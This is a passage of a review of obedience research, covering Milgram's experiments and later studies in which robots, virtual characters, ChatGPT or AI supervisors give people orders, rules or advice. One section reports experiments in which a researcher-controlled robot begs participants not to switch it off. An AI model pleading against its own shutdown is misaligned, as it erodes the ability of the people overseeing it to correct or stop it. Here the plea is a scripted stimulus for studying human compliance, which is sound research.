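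Even the short versions are hard to compare. The gap between Burger's 70% and the 90% in the Polish test-only group does not show that Poles are more obedient than Americans, because the procedures and measures differed. Dolinski and Grzyb removed the learner's last cry to be released, and they counted people who pressed the tenth switch, while Burger counted those willing to go beyond it. These studies show that high obedience was not limited to Americans in the 1960s, but they cannot be used to rank countries.

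### Why people obey

Milgram's explanation was that people under orders enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as instruments of someone else's will and pass responsibility to the authority. This fits the high obedience rate when someone else pressed the switch. It also fits what a participant called Brandt said when she refused to go on, as quoted in *The Perils of Obedience*: "I don't want to be responsible for anything happening to him."

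But people who obey do not disown responsibility as readily as the theory implies. When Milgram asked participants to divide responsibility for the learner's suffering, the obedient ones gave the experimenter only slightly more than they gave themselves. *Conflict experience and resolution underlying obedience to authority* (Götz, Mitschke and Eder, 2023) tested this by leading participants to believe that they were shredding live beetles in a coffee grinder, though a hidden compartment kept the beetles safe. In the first experiment, 96% complied when the experimenter simply told them to, and 32% when he stressed that the choice was theirs. In the second, the figures were 71% and 37%, and those who complied felt more responsible for the live beetles than for coffee beans or dead beetles. However, they rated their responsibility afterwards, when people may blame themselves more than they do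 in the moment.

The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam argue that Milgram's participants obeyed because they identified with the experimenter's scientific project. They call this "engaged followership". Social psychologists and students rated how much they expected participants to identify with the experimenter in 15 versions of Milgram's experiment, and obedience was higher in the versions with higher ratings. In an online study, appeals to science kept people working on an unpleasant task, while orders did not.

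The evidence against engaged followership is stronger. Dolinski and Grzyb note that the online task harmed nobody. They also cite an experiment in which Grzyb and colleagues presented the memory test as commercial market research, and obedience was just as high. Uzelac and Yang cite the pooled analysis by Haslam, Loughnan and Perry in support of the account, saying that scientific legitimacy mattered most. But that analysis showed no effect of moving the experiment away from Yale and, if anything, more obedience to a peer than to a scientist.

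The session tapes also seem to count against engaged followership. PsyPost reports that Kaposi and Sumeghy checked 136 sessions for breaches of the memory-test procedure, such as reading a question while the learner was screaming. Participants who went to the end broke the procedure in 48.4% of shock sequences, compared with 30.6% for those who quit. Some of that gap may reflect timing, because breaches became more common as the protests grew louder, and those who quit missed the later stages. Still, people devoted to the experiment would presumably have followed its procedure more carefully.

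A simpler explanation is gradual escalation. The first switch gives a barely noticeable shock and each later one adds only 15 volts, so there is no obvious place to stop. In the first experiment, most refusals came when the learner's pounding gave participants a clear point to stop. But when participants faced the same small steps and chose the shock levels themselves, only one in 40 went to the maximum, so small steps may make an order easier to follow but do not explain the obedience on their own.

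People may also find it hard to defy someone in person. Dolinski and Grzyb describe participants as caught between hurting the learner and letting down the experimenter, which would explain why obedience depends on who is in the room. They also cite an analysis by Künstler, who found average obedience rates of 11% in Milgram's versions where participants could stop without a confrontation and 55% where they could not.

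The prods offer some support for this. Kaposi, in *Please continue*, analysed 140 taped sessions and found that the experimenter used the polite first prod far more often than the other three combined, and that it almost always worked. When the experimenter argued, participants tended to leave. Critics of Milgram infer that participants were not obeying orders at all, since the fourth prod, the only one worded as an outright order, always failed. Dolinski and Grzyb reply that a polite request from an authority can be an implicit command, and that the fourth prod's "no other choice" contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave. The second point fits the modern studies better than Milgram's first study, for which he reports only a promise that the men could keep their money.

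### Did participants believe in the shocks?

All these explanations assume that participants thought they were hurting someone. Milgram maintained that nearly all of them did, and the men in his first experiment gave the last shocks an average pain rating of 13.4 out of 14. But his assistant, Taketo Murata, compared participants' belief in the shocks with their behaviour, and Milgram never published the results.

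Perry, Brannigan and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, reanalysed this material and found that in 18 of the 23 versions, participants who fully believed in the shocks stopped at lower voltages than those with doubts. Dolan (2019), in *Unpublished data from Stanley Milgram’s experiments cast doubt on his claims*, quotes Gina Perry as saying that people who believed the learner was in pain were two and a half times more likely to defy the experimenter. If so, some participants who appeared obedient continued because they thought the shocks were fake and had little reason to refuse. Perry also stresses that 56% of participants were defiant. The other 44% are those who obeyed in the pooled analysis, and the split depends on which versions Milgram chose to run.

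Niemi, Machery and Doris disagree, citing their own reanalysis, in which participants overwhelmingly said they had believed the shocks were real. Obedient and disobedient participants reported very similar levels of belief. They also ask why people would have been so distressed by shocks they knew were fake.

Participants described their beliefs after the session, which weakens the evidence that disbelief led them to obey. By then, those who had gone to 450 volts had an obvious motive to say that they had suspected a trick. The doubt they reported may therefore have been an excuse for obeying rather than the reason they obeyed. The same objection applies to 91 interviews recorded right after the sessions, in which most obedient participants said they had continued because they thought the learner was not really being harmed.

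Doubt also does not fully excuse compliance. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the screams are real still has a strong reason to stop. Under the harm standard, that person's compliance is undue, though less clearly so than that of someone who firmly believes the screams are real.

### If a machine gives the orders

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when a machine takes the experimenter's place:

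| Explanation | Prediction for a machine |
|---|---|
| Passing responsibility upward | Less compliance, unless people see an accountable person or institution behind the machine |
| Identification with the project | Similar compliance if the machine serves the same project |
| Gradual escalation | Similar compliance if the steps are the same size |
| Fear of confrontation | Less compliance, especially with a machine that seems to have no feelings to hurt |
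| Disbelief in the harm | More compliance if people assume that nobody would let a machine injure someone |

Fewer volunteers kept renaming files for the robot than for the man. This could be partly because they found it harder to pass responsibility to the robot, and partly because they were less afraid of confronting it. An experimenter could test these explanations separately by telling some participants who is responsible for the robot, and letting others quit by pressing a button instead of refusing aloud.

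### What AI studies borrowed

Cormier and colleagues copied Milgram's prods and his practice of restarting them at each objection. Their repeated assurances that volunteers could leave resemble Burger's. A later Polish study had a robot run the obedience-lite procedure itself, so it shares that procedure's problem of scores near the maximum.

Researchers studying robots have been slower to copy Milgram's most useful comparison, in which participants chose the shock level themselves. The file-renaming experiment had no equivalent condition.

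It is harder to tell whether participants believe the setup when a robot gives the instructions. Like Milgram's participants, they may doubt that the task matters or that anyone is being hurt, but they may also doubt that the robot is acting on its own. If researchers ask about these doubts afterwards, participants may again claim disbelief to excuse their obedience, and asking beforehand may reveal the deception.

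A robot can prod participants more consistently than a human experimenter, because it can repeat the same recorded words to everyone. Milgram's experimenter often strayed from his four prods, as Haslam and colleagues point out. But when a hidden person operates the robot (a "Wizard of Oz" set-up), as in the file-renaming study, the operator still has to judge when a participant is hesitating, unless fixed rules determine when to prod.

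## Experiments with robots and virtual characters in charge

### Harming another person

Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, had a humanoid robot give the orders to 20 people in the ten-switch "obedience lite" version of Milgram's experiment, and a professor give them to another 20. In each group, 18 people pressed all ten switches. According to Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to*, the two who refused the robot both stopped at the eighth switch, and of the two who refused the professor, one stopped at the seventh and one at the ninth.

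It seems clear that most people will give what they believe are painful shocks when a robot tells them to. A result of 18 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70% to 97%, and even 70% is a large majority. But Grzyb and colleagues also concluded that it made no difference whether a robot or a professor gave the orders, and 40 people are too few to show that. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is

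$$(p_R - p_H) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_R(1-p_R)}{n_R} + \frac{p_H(1-p_H)}{n_H}} = 0 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{20}} = 0 \pm 0.19$$

where p is the share who obeyed the robot (R) or the human (H), and n is the size of each group. The robot's true obedience rate could therefore be 19 points below the professor's, or 19 points above it. The formula is rough when rates are close to 100%. Newcombe's method, which copes better with such rates, widens the range to 21 points either way. To have a good chance of ruling out a gap of more than 10 points, the researchers would have needed about 150 people in each group.

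The scale stopped at 150 volts, so if people defy a robot sooner than a professor only once the learner is in serious distress, the experiment could not have detected the difference, even with more participants. It also had no group that chose its own shock levels, so nobody knows how many people would have pressed all ten switches without orders. Milgram did run such a group, but the figure usually quoted from it is the share who went to 450 volts, not the share who reached 150.

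### Tedious work

In Cormier and colleagues' file-renaming experiment, 46% of participants stayed to the end for the robot and 86% for a man in a lab coat. The batches grew from 10 files to 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and finally 5,000. According to IEEE Spectrum, participants had to object five times to leave before the 80 minutes were up. Some argued with the robot or proposed compromises, and Vice reports that people complained to it more crudely than to the man, sometimes swearing. The percentages would fit groups of only 13 and 14 people (6 of 13 and 12 of 14). Groups that small would leave the 40-point gap uncertain, and the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 72 points.

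A 2016 article by Geiskkovitch and colleagues probably includes the same participants, so it is probably not an independent replication. It reports the same figures for the small humanoid (46%) and the human (86%), and Cormier is one of its authors. It also reports that 38% of participants obeyed a disc-shaped Roomba and 50% obeyed a machine resembling a computer server. *Autonomy, Embodiment, and Obedience to Robots*, by three of the same researchers, had already described an experiment with these bodies and 32 participants. The researchers found no effect of the robot's body, or of whether it seemed to act on its own, but with so few people spread over several robots, they could have detected only a very large effect. Anyone pooling the literature should treat the three publications as one project.

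*Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* provides stronger evidence that people comply longer with a human. Haring, Satterfield and colleagues had people search blurry radar images for hostile vehicles. Participants were supposed to practise until they felt ready for a test. After every 25 images they saw a made-up score that was always just above the pass mark. The first four times a participant clicked to move on to the test, a coach urged more practice, using prompts adapted from Milgram's. The fifth click ended the session without a test. The researchers measured how long people practised between the first click and the fifth.

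| Coach | 60 civilians | 91 air force cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 21.5 minutes | 27.6 minutes |
| Nao, a small humanoid | 9.6 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Modified Roomba | 9.8 minutes | 11.4 minutes |
| Baxter, a humanoid about six feet tall | not used | 7.8 minutes |

Chance cannot plausibly explain gaps this large between the human and the robots, and the first experiment may understate them. Haring and colleagues excluded seven civilians who did not finish within the hour. They may well have kept practising for a long time, so if most of them had the human coach, the true average for the human coach was higher than 21.5 minutes.

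The gap among the cadets partly reflects rank. Most of them were first-year students and their human coach was a fourth-year cadet, in an institution that trains people to follow orders from their seniors. The robots had no rank. This difference could explain why the cadets practised longer than the civilians for a human but not for a robot, although the two experiments also used different coaches.

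It is less clear how much of this practice was undue. Participants had evidence that they could stop, because their scores indicated that they were ready and the coach acknowledged in its third prompt that their performance was adequate. But someone facing a difficult test has a reason to practise, whatever a coach says. Haring and colleagues suggest adding a condition with no visible or audible coach. Without that comparison, the 10 minutes that people practised with the robots cannot be attributed to the instructions, because some people might have carried on after any interruption.

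Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, again used a file-renaming task, with a humanoid robot called Pepper in charge. In the study, 63% of participants obeyed the robot and 75% obeyed a human. A 12-point gap would need about 110 people in each group to be statistically significant, far more than most experiments of this kind recruit.

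People also worked more slowly for the robot. They renamed an average of 224 files, compared with 355 for the human, according to SWPS University, where the researchers work. People who quit early must account for some of the shortfall. The average time per file was 82 seconds with the robot and 23 with the human. At 82 seconds each, 224 files would take about five hours, so the 82 seconds is presumably the average of each person's time per file, pulled up by a few people who had almost stopped working.

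People can resist by working more slowly without refusing, and the full-compliance share does not measure this. In the radar experiments, by contrast, people were as accurate for a robot coach as for a human one. They may have cared more about that work because they expected a test on it, whereas renaming files teaches no skill.

### Embarrassing and odd acts

*Would you Follow my Instructions if I was not Human?* (Schneeberger, Ehrhardt and colleagues, 2019) replaced the robot with an animated woman on a screen. The researchers told 60 female students that the study was a trial of a new creativity test. Half took instructions from the virtual woman and half from a real woman on a video call. The 18 tasks grew more embarrassing, according to an earlier group's ratings. The first was to write down rhymes for "tree", and later ones included galloping across the room like a horse, saying something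 really insulting and picking one's nose. The last was to pocket a pen discreetly on the way out.

About 45% of participants completed all 18 tasks, with no significant difference between the two instructors. Participants also reported similar levels of stress and shame with each. Again, the groups are too small to establish that the instructors had equal authority: with 30 people in each, the 95% interval for the difference in completion rates is about 25 percentage points either way.

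Schneeberger and colleagues cite a similar result by Menne, who had a Nao robot or a human give people eight odd or embarrassing orders, such as tearing a page out of a book. Seventy-six percent of the people who took orders from the robot carried out all eight, compared with 77% of those who took them from the human.

Aroyo and colleagues had a robot make 14 requests that became harder to justify morally, repeating any that a participant did not carry out. The robot was a lifelike copy of the well-known Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction* (Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi, 2024) reports that most participants hesitated but obeyed. Because the robot had a professor's face, this result is weak evidence of how much authority an ordinary robot would have.

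Bainbridge and colleagues compared responses to the same robot in the room and on video. People complied with unusual requests, such as throwing a book into a rubbish bin, more often when the robot was physically present. Throwing away a book does little harm, and people could easily have assumed that the researchers would retrieve it.

In other experiments, the robot asked for something for itself. Őrsi and colleagues had 106 students guide a Nao robot across a board of picture tiles, or complete a similar task with it. The experimenter had told them to switch the robot off at the end. When they reached for the button, the robot said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." The researchers recorded 35 students, or 33%, as leaving it on. In an earlier experiment by Horstmann and colleagues, 13 of 43 people left a pleading robot on, according to Popular Science's *Humans have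 a hard time ‘killing’ robots*. The share was almost the same even though Horstmann's experimenter had only said that participants could switch the robot off if they liked.

All 35 students switched the robot off once the experimenter assured them that doing so would not harm it, so the result does not show that a third of people will side with a robot against a human. The 35 apparently include students who told the experimenter that they didn't know what to do, as well as those who refused outright. Some may also have hesitated for reasons other than the robot's plea, such as fear of breaking an expensive machine, since the experiment had no comparison group whose robot stayed silent.

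### Emergencies and public places

*People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust* (Schneier, 2016) quotes an account of an evacuation experiment in which Robinette and colleagues asked 42 volunteers to follow a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a meeting room. For some volunteers, the robot went to the wrong room first and circled twice. For others, it stopped moving, and an experimenter told them that it had broken down. Robinette says that when smoke later filled the corridor, all the volunteers followed the robot towards the back exit, however badly it had performed before.

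The researchers expected people to ignore a robot that had just failed, and people did stop trusting such a robot in their earlier simulations, which lacked a realistic emergency. They suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. The experiment cannot confirm this, because it had no human guide for comparison. Someone who opens a door onto smoke and sees a single lit sign may follow it whether or not they regard it as an authority, and some people would also follow a lit arrow on the wall.

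Agrawal and Williams tested a robot security guard outside the laboratory, in a study that *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews. On two Sunday afternoons, the robot stood in front of one of the main exits of a public building and told people who approached that the exit was closed and to use another one 30 metres away. When the robot only spoke and held a sign, 29 of 37 people took the other exit (78%). When it had no sign but spread its arms and grew taller if people kept coming, 29 of 48 did so (60%). People rated the second version as more aggressive. The 18-point drop is just within the range of chance, but it doesn't support the idea that people are more likely to obey a threatening robot.

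These rates overstate the influence of the instruction. The robot stood between people and both the door and the button that opened it, so some may have chosen the other exit to avoid squeezing past a large machine. A baseline condition with the same robot switched off in the same spot would have separated the effect of the instruction from that of the obstacle.

Following the guard meant only a short walk, but opening a door for a robot can put others at risk. In *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017), a robot asked passers-by to let it into a locked student residence at Harvard. Only 3 of 16 people who were alone let it in. When the researchers disguised it as a food-delivery robot, 16 of 21 did. The robot and its request were the same, so the difference presumably came from the disguise giving it an obvious reason to be there, and a burglar could use the same disguise.

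### Why the results differ

Comparisons with a human produced equal compliance in some experiments and a large gap in others:

| Study | Demand | Machine | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grzyb and colleagues | Shock a learner | 90% | 90% |
| Menne | Eight odd or embarrassing acts | 76% | 77% |
| Schneeberger and colleagues | 18 increasingly embarrassing acts | about 45% | about 45% |
| Maj and colleagues | Rename files | 63% | 75% |
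| Cormier and colleagues | Rename files | 46% | 86% |
| Haring and colleagues, civilians | Keep practising | about 10 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Haring and colleagues, cadets | Keep practising | 8 to 11 minutes | 28 minutes |

People seem to obey a machine as much as a human when the demand is painful or embarrassing, but to obey the machine less when the demand is boring. Some of this pattern may be due to chance, because the samples were small. The shock and virtual-instructor experiments are both compatible with a true gap of 12 points, the gap Maj and colleagues found for file renaming. The radar experiments are the hardest to reconcile with machines and humans having equal authority, because people practised two to three times as long for the human as for the machine.

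The type of task could itself affect compliance. A boring task gives a participant an hour to get annoyed, test the robot's reaction and try again, while an embarrassing act is over in seconds, often before the person has worked out how to refuse. No experiment has varied the length of a task while keeping everything else the same, so this explanation remains a guess.

The fear-of-confrontation account of Milgram's results fits the pattern better than the other accounts do. Participants in the radar experiments talked back to the robot, sometimes in strong language. The account may also explain why Schneeberger and colleagues found no gap. Their human instructor appeared only on a video call, and Milgram's participants disobeyed far more often when the experimenter was out of the room. In the file-renaming and radar experiments with large gaps, the human was usually there in person, though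 half of the civilians in the radar experiment saw their coach on live video. The shock experiment fits less well, but nearly everyone obeyed in that one anyway.

The equal rates are unlikely to mean that people's lower embarrassment in front of a machine made up for its weaker authority. Schneeberger and colleagues found that their participants reported as much shame with the virtual woman as with the real one, although they also cite a mock medical examination in which people felt less shame in front of a plain box than in front of a humanoid robot.

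Present evidence does not show that the results depend on whether the task harms somebody. Only Grzyb and colleagues directly compared robot and human orders to hurt another person, and the compliance rates they found were too high to reveal much. To isolate the effect of harm, a researcher would need to have the same robot give the same orders with and without a victim.

Physical presence has a modest effect. Bainbridge and colleagues found that people complied more with a robot in the room than with the same robot on video. In the radar experiment with civilians, people practised for 15.6 minutes with a coach in the room and 11.7 minutes with one on video, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Those averages include the human coach, so they do not establish that a robot's presence makes a difference. The robot's shape and size seem to matter even less. Disc-shaped and human-shaped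 robots got similar results in both the file-renaming and the radar experiments, and cadets practised no longer with the six-foot Baxter than with the small robots.

A robot's legitimacy may affect compliance more than its body does. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* mentions an experiment by Jois and Wagner in which people were less likely to comply with punishments when a robot administered them. In the radar experiments, several participants complained that the coach's feedback was not very helpful. Haring and colleagues suspect that this undermined the robots' authority, while ordinary social pressure protected the human coach from the same complaint.

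In *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (2021), Saunderson and Nejat tested both formal authority, which comes from a role such as boss or teacher, and real authority, which comes from control over things like rewards and penalties. Thirty-two people did memory tasks and puzzles with a Pepper robot. They gave an answer, heard the robot's suggestion and gave a final answer. For half of them, Pepper was the only experimenter they met, while for the other half, Saunderson was the experimenter and introduced Pepper as a helper. Everyone did the tasks twice, once with the robot offering money for correct answers and once with it imposing fines for wrong ones, according to the University of Toronto's *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*.

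The helper was more persuasive. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that it persuaded about 60% of both men and women, while the robot in charge persuaded about 25% of men and 45% of women. Saunderson argues that people obey an authority only if they regard it as legitimate, which requires some sense of shared identity and trust that it can help them reach a common goal. Most participants had neither with a robot they had just met. The difference between men and women is weak evidence because it comes from about 16 people in the authority group.

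This result concerns advice, which may be why it seems to contradict the obedience experiments. People who get a puzzle wrong want help, so they have a reason to listen to a robot that acts as a helper. Someone who wants to stop renaming files does not want help to continue, so a robot's friendliness may have little effect. Saunderson and Nejat's result therefore does not show that a robot giving unwelcome orders would get more obedience by posing as a colleague.

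Other experiments found that robots with authority influence people more. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* calls the findings mixed, and cites an experiment in which participants worked with both a human and a robot and were more influenced by whichever had authority.

### The person at the controls

A hidden operator controlled many of these robots. This approach, called the Wizard of Oz method, lets researchers study machines that do not exist yet, and Cormier and colleagues had almost no alternative in 2013 when they wanted a robot that could argue. Their operator sat in the next room and chose between prepared lines and improvised ones. To give the operator time to react, the researchers told participants that the robot needed "thinking time", which it indicated with a blinking light on its chest.

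Such an operator can bias the comparison with a human. Cormier and colleagues deliberately made the robot's replies less varied than the man's because they thought people would expect that of a robot. Part of the 40-point gap may therefore come from the man's more varied replies. The operator also knows what the experiment is about and can unintentionally give a wavering participant a slightly longer pause or a better-chosen reply.

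Fixed rules reduce the problem of hidden operators improvising. Haring and colleagues' robots ran by themselves, reacting to each image a participant submitted and each click on the button. Both the robots and the human coach ignored any question the script didn't cover. The gap between human and robot remained, so improvisation by a hidden operator cannot fully explain it. Maj and colleagues used a simple rule for when to prod participants, such as after a pause in work of more than ten seconds. Such a rule is consistent, but it counts a pause to stretch as reluctance to continue.

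Participants may also realise that a person is controlling the robot, as Vice reports some did in Cormier's experiment. For them, the experiment compared a man in a lab coat with a man speaking through a robot. Geiskkovitch and colleagues found no effect of perceived autonomy on obedience, which suggests that this suspicion makes little difference, but their groups were too small to rule out an effect.

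In Őrsi and colleagues' experiment, the operator was even closer. The experimenter controlled the robot from a laptop behind a partition in the same room, supposedly staying because the robot should never be left alone. Students who heard the robot beg for its life might reasonably have wondered whether the experimenter was waiting to see what they would do. Some of their hesitation could therefore be a demand effect, meaning that they were reacting to what they thought the experimenter wanted.

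### Are people obeying the researchers?

Even when a robot has no hidden operator, researchers recruit the participant, introduce the robot, and decide when the session ends. *Authoritative Robots* argues that robots in such experiments have authority only because somebody first presents them as legitimate experimenters or connects them with a human authority.

Cormier and colleagues told volunteers that they were helping the engineering department test a new robot, so putting up with its demands was a way to help the engineers. When the robot ended a session and said it was notifying the lead researcher, several people looked nervous or guilty. One begged it not to and apologised for wanting to stop the research. Yet 76% of participants described the robot as a legitimate authority. The two reactions are compatible, since people can accept a robot's authority while worrying about what the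 researcher in charge will think.

The same objection applies to the evacuation experiment. The researchers had asked the volunteers to follow the robot, so continuing to follow it when the alarm went off may have seemed like part of the instructions. Saunderson and Nejat's result also fits this objection, since a human had introduced the more persuasive robot, and people who found a robot running the session alone looked around for the person in charge.

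If people were obeying only the researchers, they should have complied about equally whether the researchers spoke through a robot or a human assistant. In the radar experiments, the same kind of experimenter introduced every coach and gave it the same job, yet participants did less than half as much extra practice for the robots as for the human. The researchers' instructions carried less authority when a robot delivered them. There is no evidence that participants took the robot as a sign that the researchers cared less about the task, which could also explain the difference.

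A better test is to remove the researchers or have them oppose the robot. Agrawal and Williams did not recruit participants in advance for their security-guard experiment, so that the researchers' authority would not pass to the robot, and most people still turned away from the exit. These people were not obeying an experimenter they had met, but they may have been obeying the building's owner, since people don't normally expect an expensive robot to be blocking a public door without permission.

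In Őrsi and colleagues' experiment, the robot asked for the opposite of what the experimenter had ordered, so the students who hesitated were not simply obeying the experimenter through the robot. This is the clearest sign that a robot has some influence of its own, though the influence was weak, because the experimenter's reassurance ended it.

Whether people are obeying the robot or the institution behind it matters a great deal for predicting what they will do in other settings. A robot backed by a university may get 90% obedience, while the same robot on a street corner, with no visible institution behind it, might get very little. The distinction hardly matters for some other purposes, such as assessing harm. If a robot's order leads someone to hurt another person, the injury is the same whether they were obeying the robot or its owner, and real machines that give orders usually have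 an owner too.

Researchers can reduce their own role without leaving the laboratory. In *A Matter of Height* (2025), the researchers told participants that the experiment was over and left them waiting for their course credits. A tall or short robot then rolled in with a tablet inviting them to fill out a questionnaire of 300 questions, and the researchers counted how many each person agreed to answer. Nobody had told the participants to cooperate with the robot, but they were still on university premises waiting for their credits, so they had a reason to be obliging.

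## Online experiments with chatbots and algorithms giving rules, orders and advice

Online experiments can recruit hundreds of people per group, far more than most of the robot experiments, but they usually present the AI only as a name on a screen or a few lines of text.

### An arbitrary rule from ChatGPT

The cleanest comparison so far is the coins task of Suri and colleagues, in which the rule is to keep losing coins until a sign changes from a minus to a plus. Participants know that the sign will change, but not that the wait will last 12 seconds and cost them $1.20. Before starting, they must correctly calculate how much they would earn by stopping before and after the change, so they know that waiting will cost them money.

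In December 2025, 977 Americans did the task through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The researchers told 487 of them that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other 490 that another American Prolific user had. The researchers expected more people to follow the human's rule, but 64.3% in the first group followed the rule and 63.9% in the second did.

Suri and colleagues also ran an equivalence test with a margin of 6.7 percentage points. The test uses a 90% confidence interval, which runs from about 4.7 points in the human's favour to 5.4 points in ChatGPT's. The whole interval falls inside the margin, so the two rates count as equivalent. The wider 95% interval extends only about 6 points either way, compared with 19 for the robot and the professor in the Polish shock experiment.

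The margin is the upper end of the demand effect estimated in an earlier study by the same group. That makes it a reasonable threshold for a small difference in this task, but a difference of that size could still matter in practice. If a company sent a rule to a million people, a 5-point gap would change what 50,000 of them did.

Waiting cost participants real money, but less than it seems. They knew that they would receive a bonus for only one of four parts of the study, picked at random. If each part was equally likely to be picked, following the rule cost 30 cents on average.

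### Whose rule was it?

The researchers, not ChatGPT, wrote the rule. They asked GPT-5 mini, the model in the free version of ChatGPT, whether it would introduce the rule, and it answered yes in 45 of 100 separate chats. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 consistently answered no. The attribution to a human source had similarly weak support, since 28.2% of 291 people in a pilot study had said they would impose the rule. No participant interacted with ChatGPT, so the experiment measured how people respond to a rule attributed to an AI.

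Participants did notice the name. Before starting, everyone had to answer a question about who had chosen the rule. Afterwards they rated, from 1 to 5, how far they had experienced the rule as coming from a real person rather than just a computer system. The average was 3.43 for the human's rule and 2.45 for ChatGPT's. The difference is clear, but both averages are close to the middle of the scale. Some people in the ChatGPT group may have felt that the rule really came from the researchers, who had put it on the screen and were paying them.

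Equal compliance may therefore mean that it hardly matters who is named as the rule's source, rather than that ChatGPT has authority. Suri, Gächter and colleagues (2026), in *The Resilience of Rule Compliance in a Polarized Society*, gave the same task to 8,340 Americans around the 2024 presidential election. When a supporter of their own party had set the rule, 52.6% of participants followed it, compared with 52.3% when a supporter of the opposing party had set it and 57.8% when the experimenter had.

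Small changes in procedure seem to affect compliance more than the source of the rule does. In the election study, 55% of participants followed a rule from a fellow Prolific user whose politics they did not know. In the ChatGPT study, 63.9% followed the same rule from the same kind of person. This nine-point difference exceeds the equivalence margin. One possible reason is that waiting cost more in the election study, about 60 pence on average, because participants were paid for one of two parts instead of one of four.

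### The missing baseline

None of these experiments had a group that did the task without a rule, so nobody can calculate the instruction effect. Without a rule, few people would probably wait, because waiting costs money and achieves nothing. Some probably still would, because they misunderstood the task or wanted to see what the sign does.

*Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025) gives some idea of how much misunderstanding could matter. Participants moved a circle across a screen to a red traffic light, where the rule was to wait for green, and their earnings fell as time passed. When nobody checked whether participants understood the payoffs, 70.0% waited, compared with 57.8% of those who first had to answer questions about the payoffs. Some of the apparent compliance in the first group may have been confusion, although the questions may also have made people think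 harder about the money. Confusion should be less of a problem in the coins task, which included such questions.

The habit of stopping at traffic lights explains little of the result. When Gächter and colleagues replaced the traffic light with a cross that disappeared, 59.7% of participants still waited. But a cross or a changing sign may itself suggest to participants that they should wait. A group that saw the sign without being given the rule would show how strong this effect is.

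Gächter and colleagues accept that following their rule is "a kind of 'experimenter-demand effect'". They do not consider this a flaw, because a rule is a demand and they wanted to know why people comply with demands. This defence is weaker for the ChatGPT study, which needs to separate the AI's demand from the experimenter's.

### Other people's disapproval

Why would anyone give up money to follow a pointless rule? Part of the answer is what they think other people do and expect. Participants in the ChatGPT group guessed that 68.3% of others would follow the rule, and those in the human group guessed 66.8%. Suri and colleagues then asked what participants would do if various shares of the others disapproved of breaking it:

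| Share of others who disapprove of breaking the rule | Would follow ChatGPT's rule | Would follow the human's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 43.9% | 44.3% |
| 81–100% | 73.9% | 79.6% |

About a third of each group would follow the rule however few people disapproved, and about one in six would always break it.

These answers describe imagined situations, but there is also experimental evidence that other people's behaviour matters. Gächter and colleagues had participants repeat the traffic-light task, some alone and some while watching the recorded moves of earlier participants. Among those who were alone, 77.2% followed the rule, compared with 55% of those who watched six people break it.

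In the coins task, participants imagined disapproval from other humans, whoever had set the rule. An AI may therefore need little authority of its own. Once people see a rule, they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't, and that social pressure supports a rule from ChatGPT as well as one from a person.

### Feeling close to the rule-setter

Participants also rated how close they felt to ChatGPT and to other Prolific users by sliding two circles together on an 11-point scale. The average rating was 3.9 for ChatGPT and 5.7 for other users. People who felt closer to the rule-setter were more willing to follow the rule in the imagined situations, by about 2 percentage points for each point on the scale.

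At that rate, ChatGPT's lower score should have lowered compliance by about 3.5 points in those situations. Compliance there was about 3 points lower in the ChatGPT group, but the difference was not statistically significant and disappeared when Suri and colleagues adjusted for closeness. So a person may have a small advantage over ChatGPT that this experiment could not reliably detect.

In the task itself, 66.8% of those who felt closer to ChatGPT followed its rule, compared with 61.7% of those who felt more distant. That gap was not significant either, but the much larger election study found a similar gap between people who felt close to the rule-setter (55.7%) and people who felt distant (50.3%).

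It isn't clear that closeness causes compliance. Participants moved the circles after the task, so following a rule may have made them feel closer to whoever set it. People who readily feel close to strangers may also care more about what others think.

Attitudes towards AI, by contrast, did not predict who followed ChatGPT's rule. People who disliked AI gave up their coins about as often as people who liked it, which is further evidence against treating compliance as a measure of trust.

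### Orders from a supervisor

Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2024) ran four experiments on unethical instructions at work, with 1,701 participants in total. Participants were consistently less likely to follow such instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The researchers attribute part of the difference to people perceiving less of a mind in the AI.

People also follow an AI supervisor less than a human one when it recommends doing the right thing, so their lower compliance with a machine's unethical orders may not mean that they are more alert to wrongdoing when a machine orders it. *Employees Adhere Less to Moral Behavior Advice from AI Supervisors* (Xu, Zhao and Yu, 2024) reports a series of experiments showing this lower compliance with moral advice, and traces it to people worrying less about how an AI would judge them. Compliance was higher when the AI supervisor seemed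 more human, and among people who tend to see machines as human.

In signal detection terms, the two results together suggest that people have a higher threshold for complying with an AI (a higher c), with no sign that they are better at telling good instructions from bad (a higher d′). An employee who ignores an AI manager's order to mislead a customer might also ignore its advice to report a safety fault. Replacing a human manager with an AI would then prevent some undue compliance but cause more undue refusal. Lanz and Xu used separate experiments, so measuring that trade-off would require giving the same people both kinds of instruction.

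Designers who make an AI supervisor more humanlike so that people follow its good advice more often may also make people more likely to follow its bad orders. This is a prediction from the results, because Xu and colleagues tested only good advice.

### Advice to be dishonest

Advice to be dishonest seems to influence people as much when it comes from an AI as when it comes from a person. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) gave participants advice that promoted either honesty or dishonesty, written either by people or by a language-processing algorithm. With both sources, advice to be dishonest made participants more dishonest, but advice to be honest did not make them more honest.

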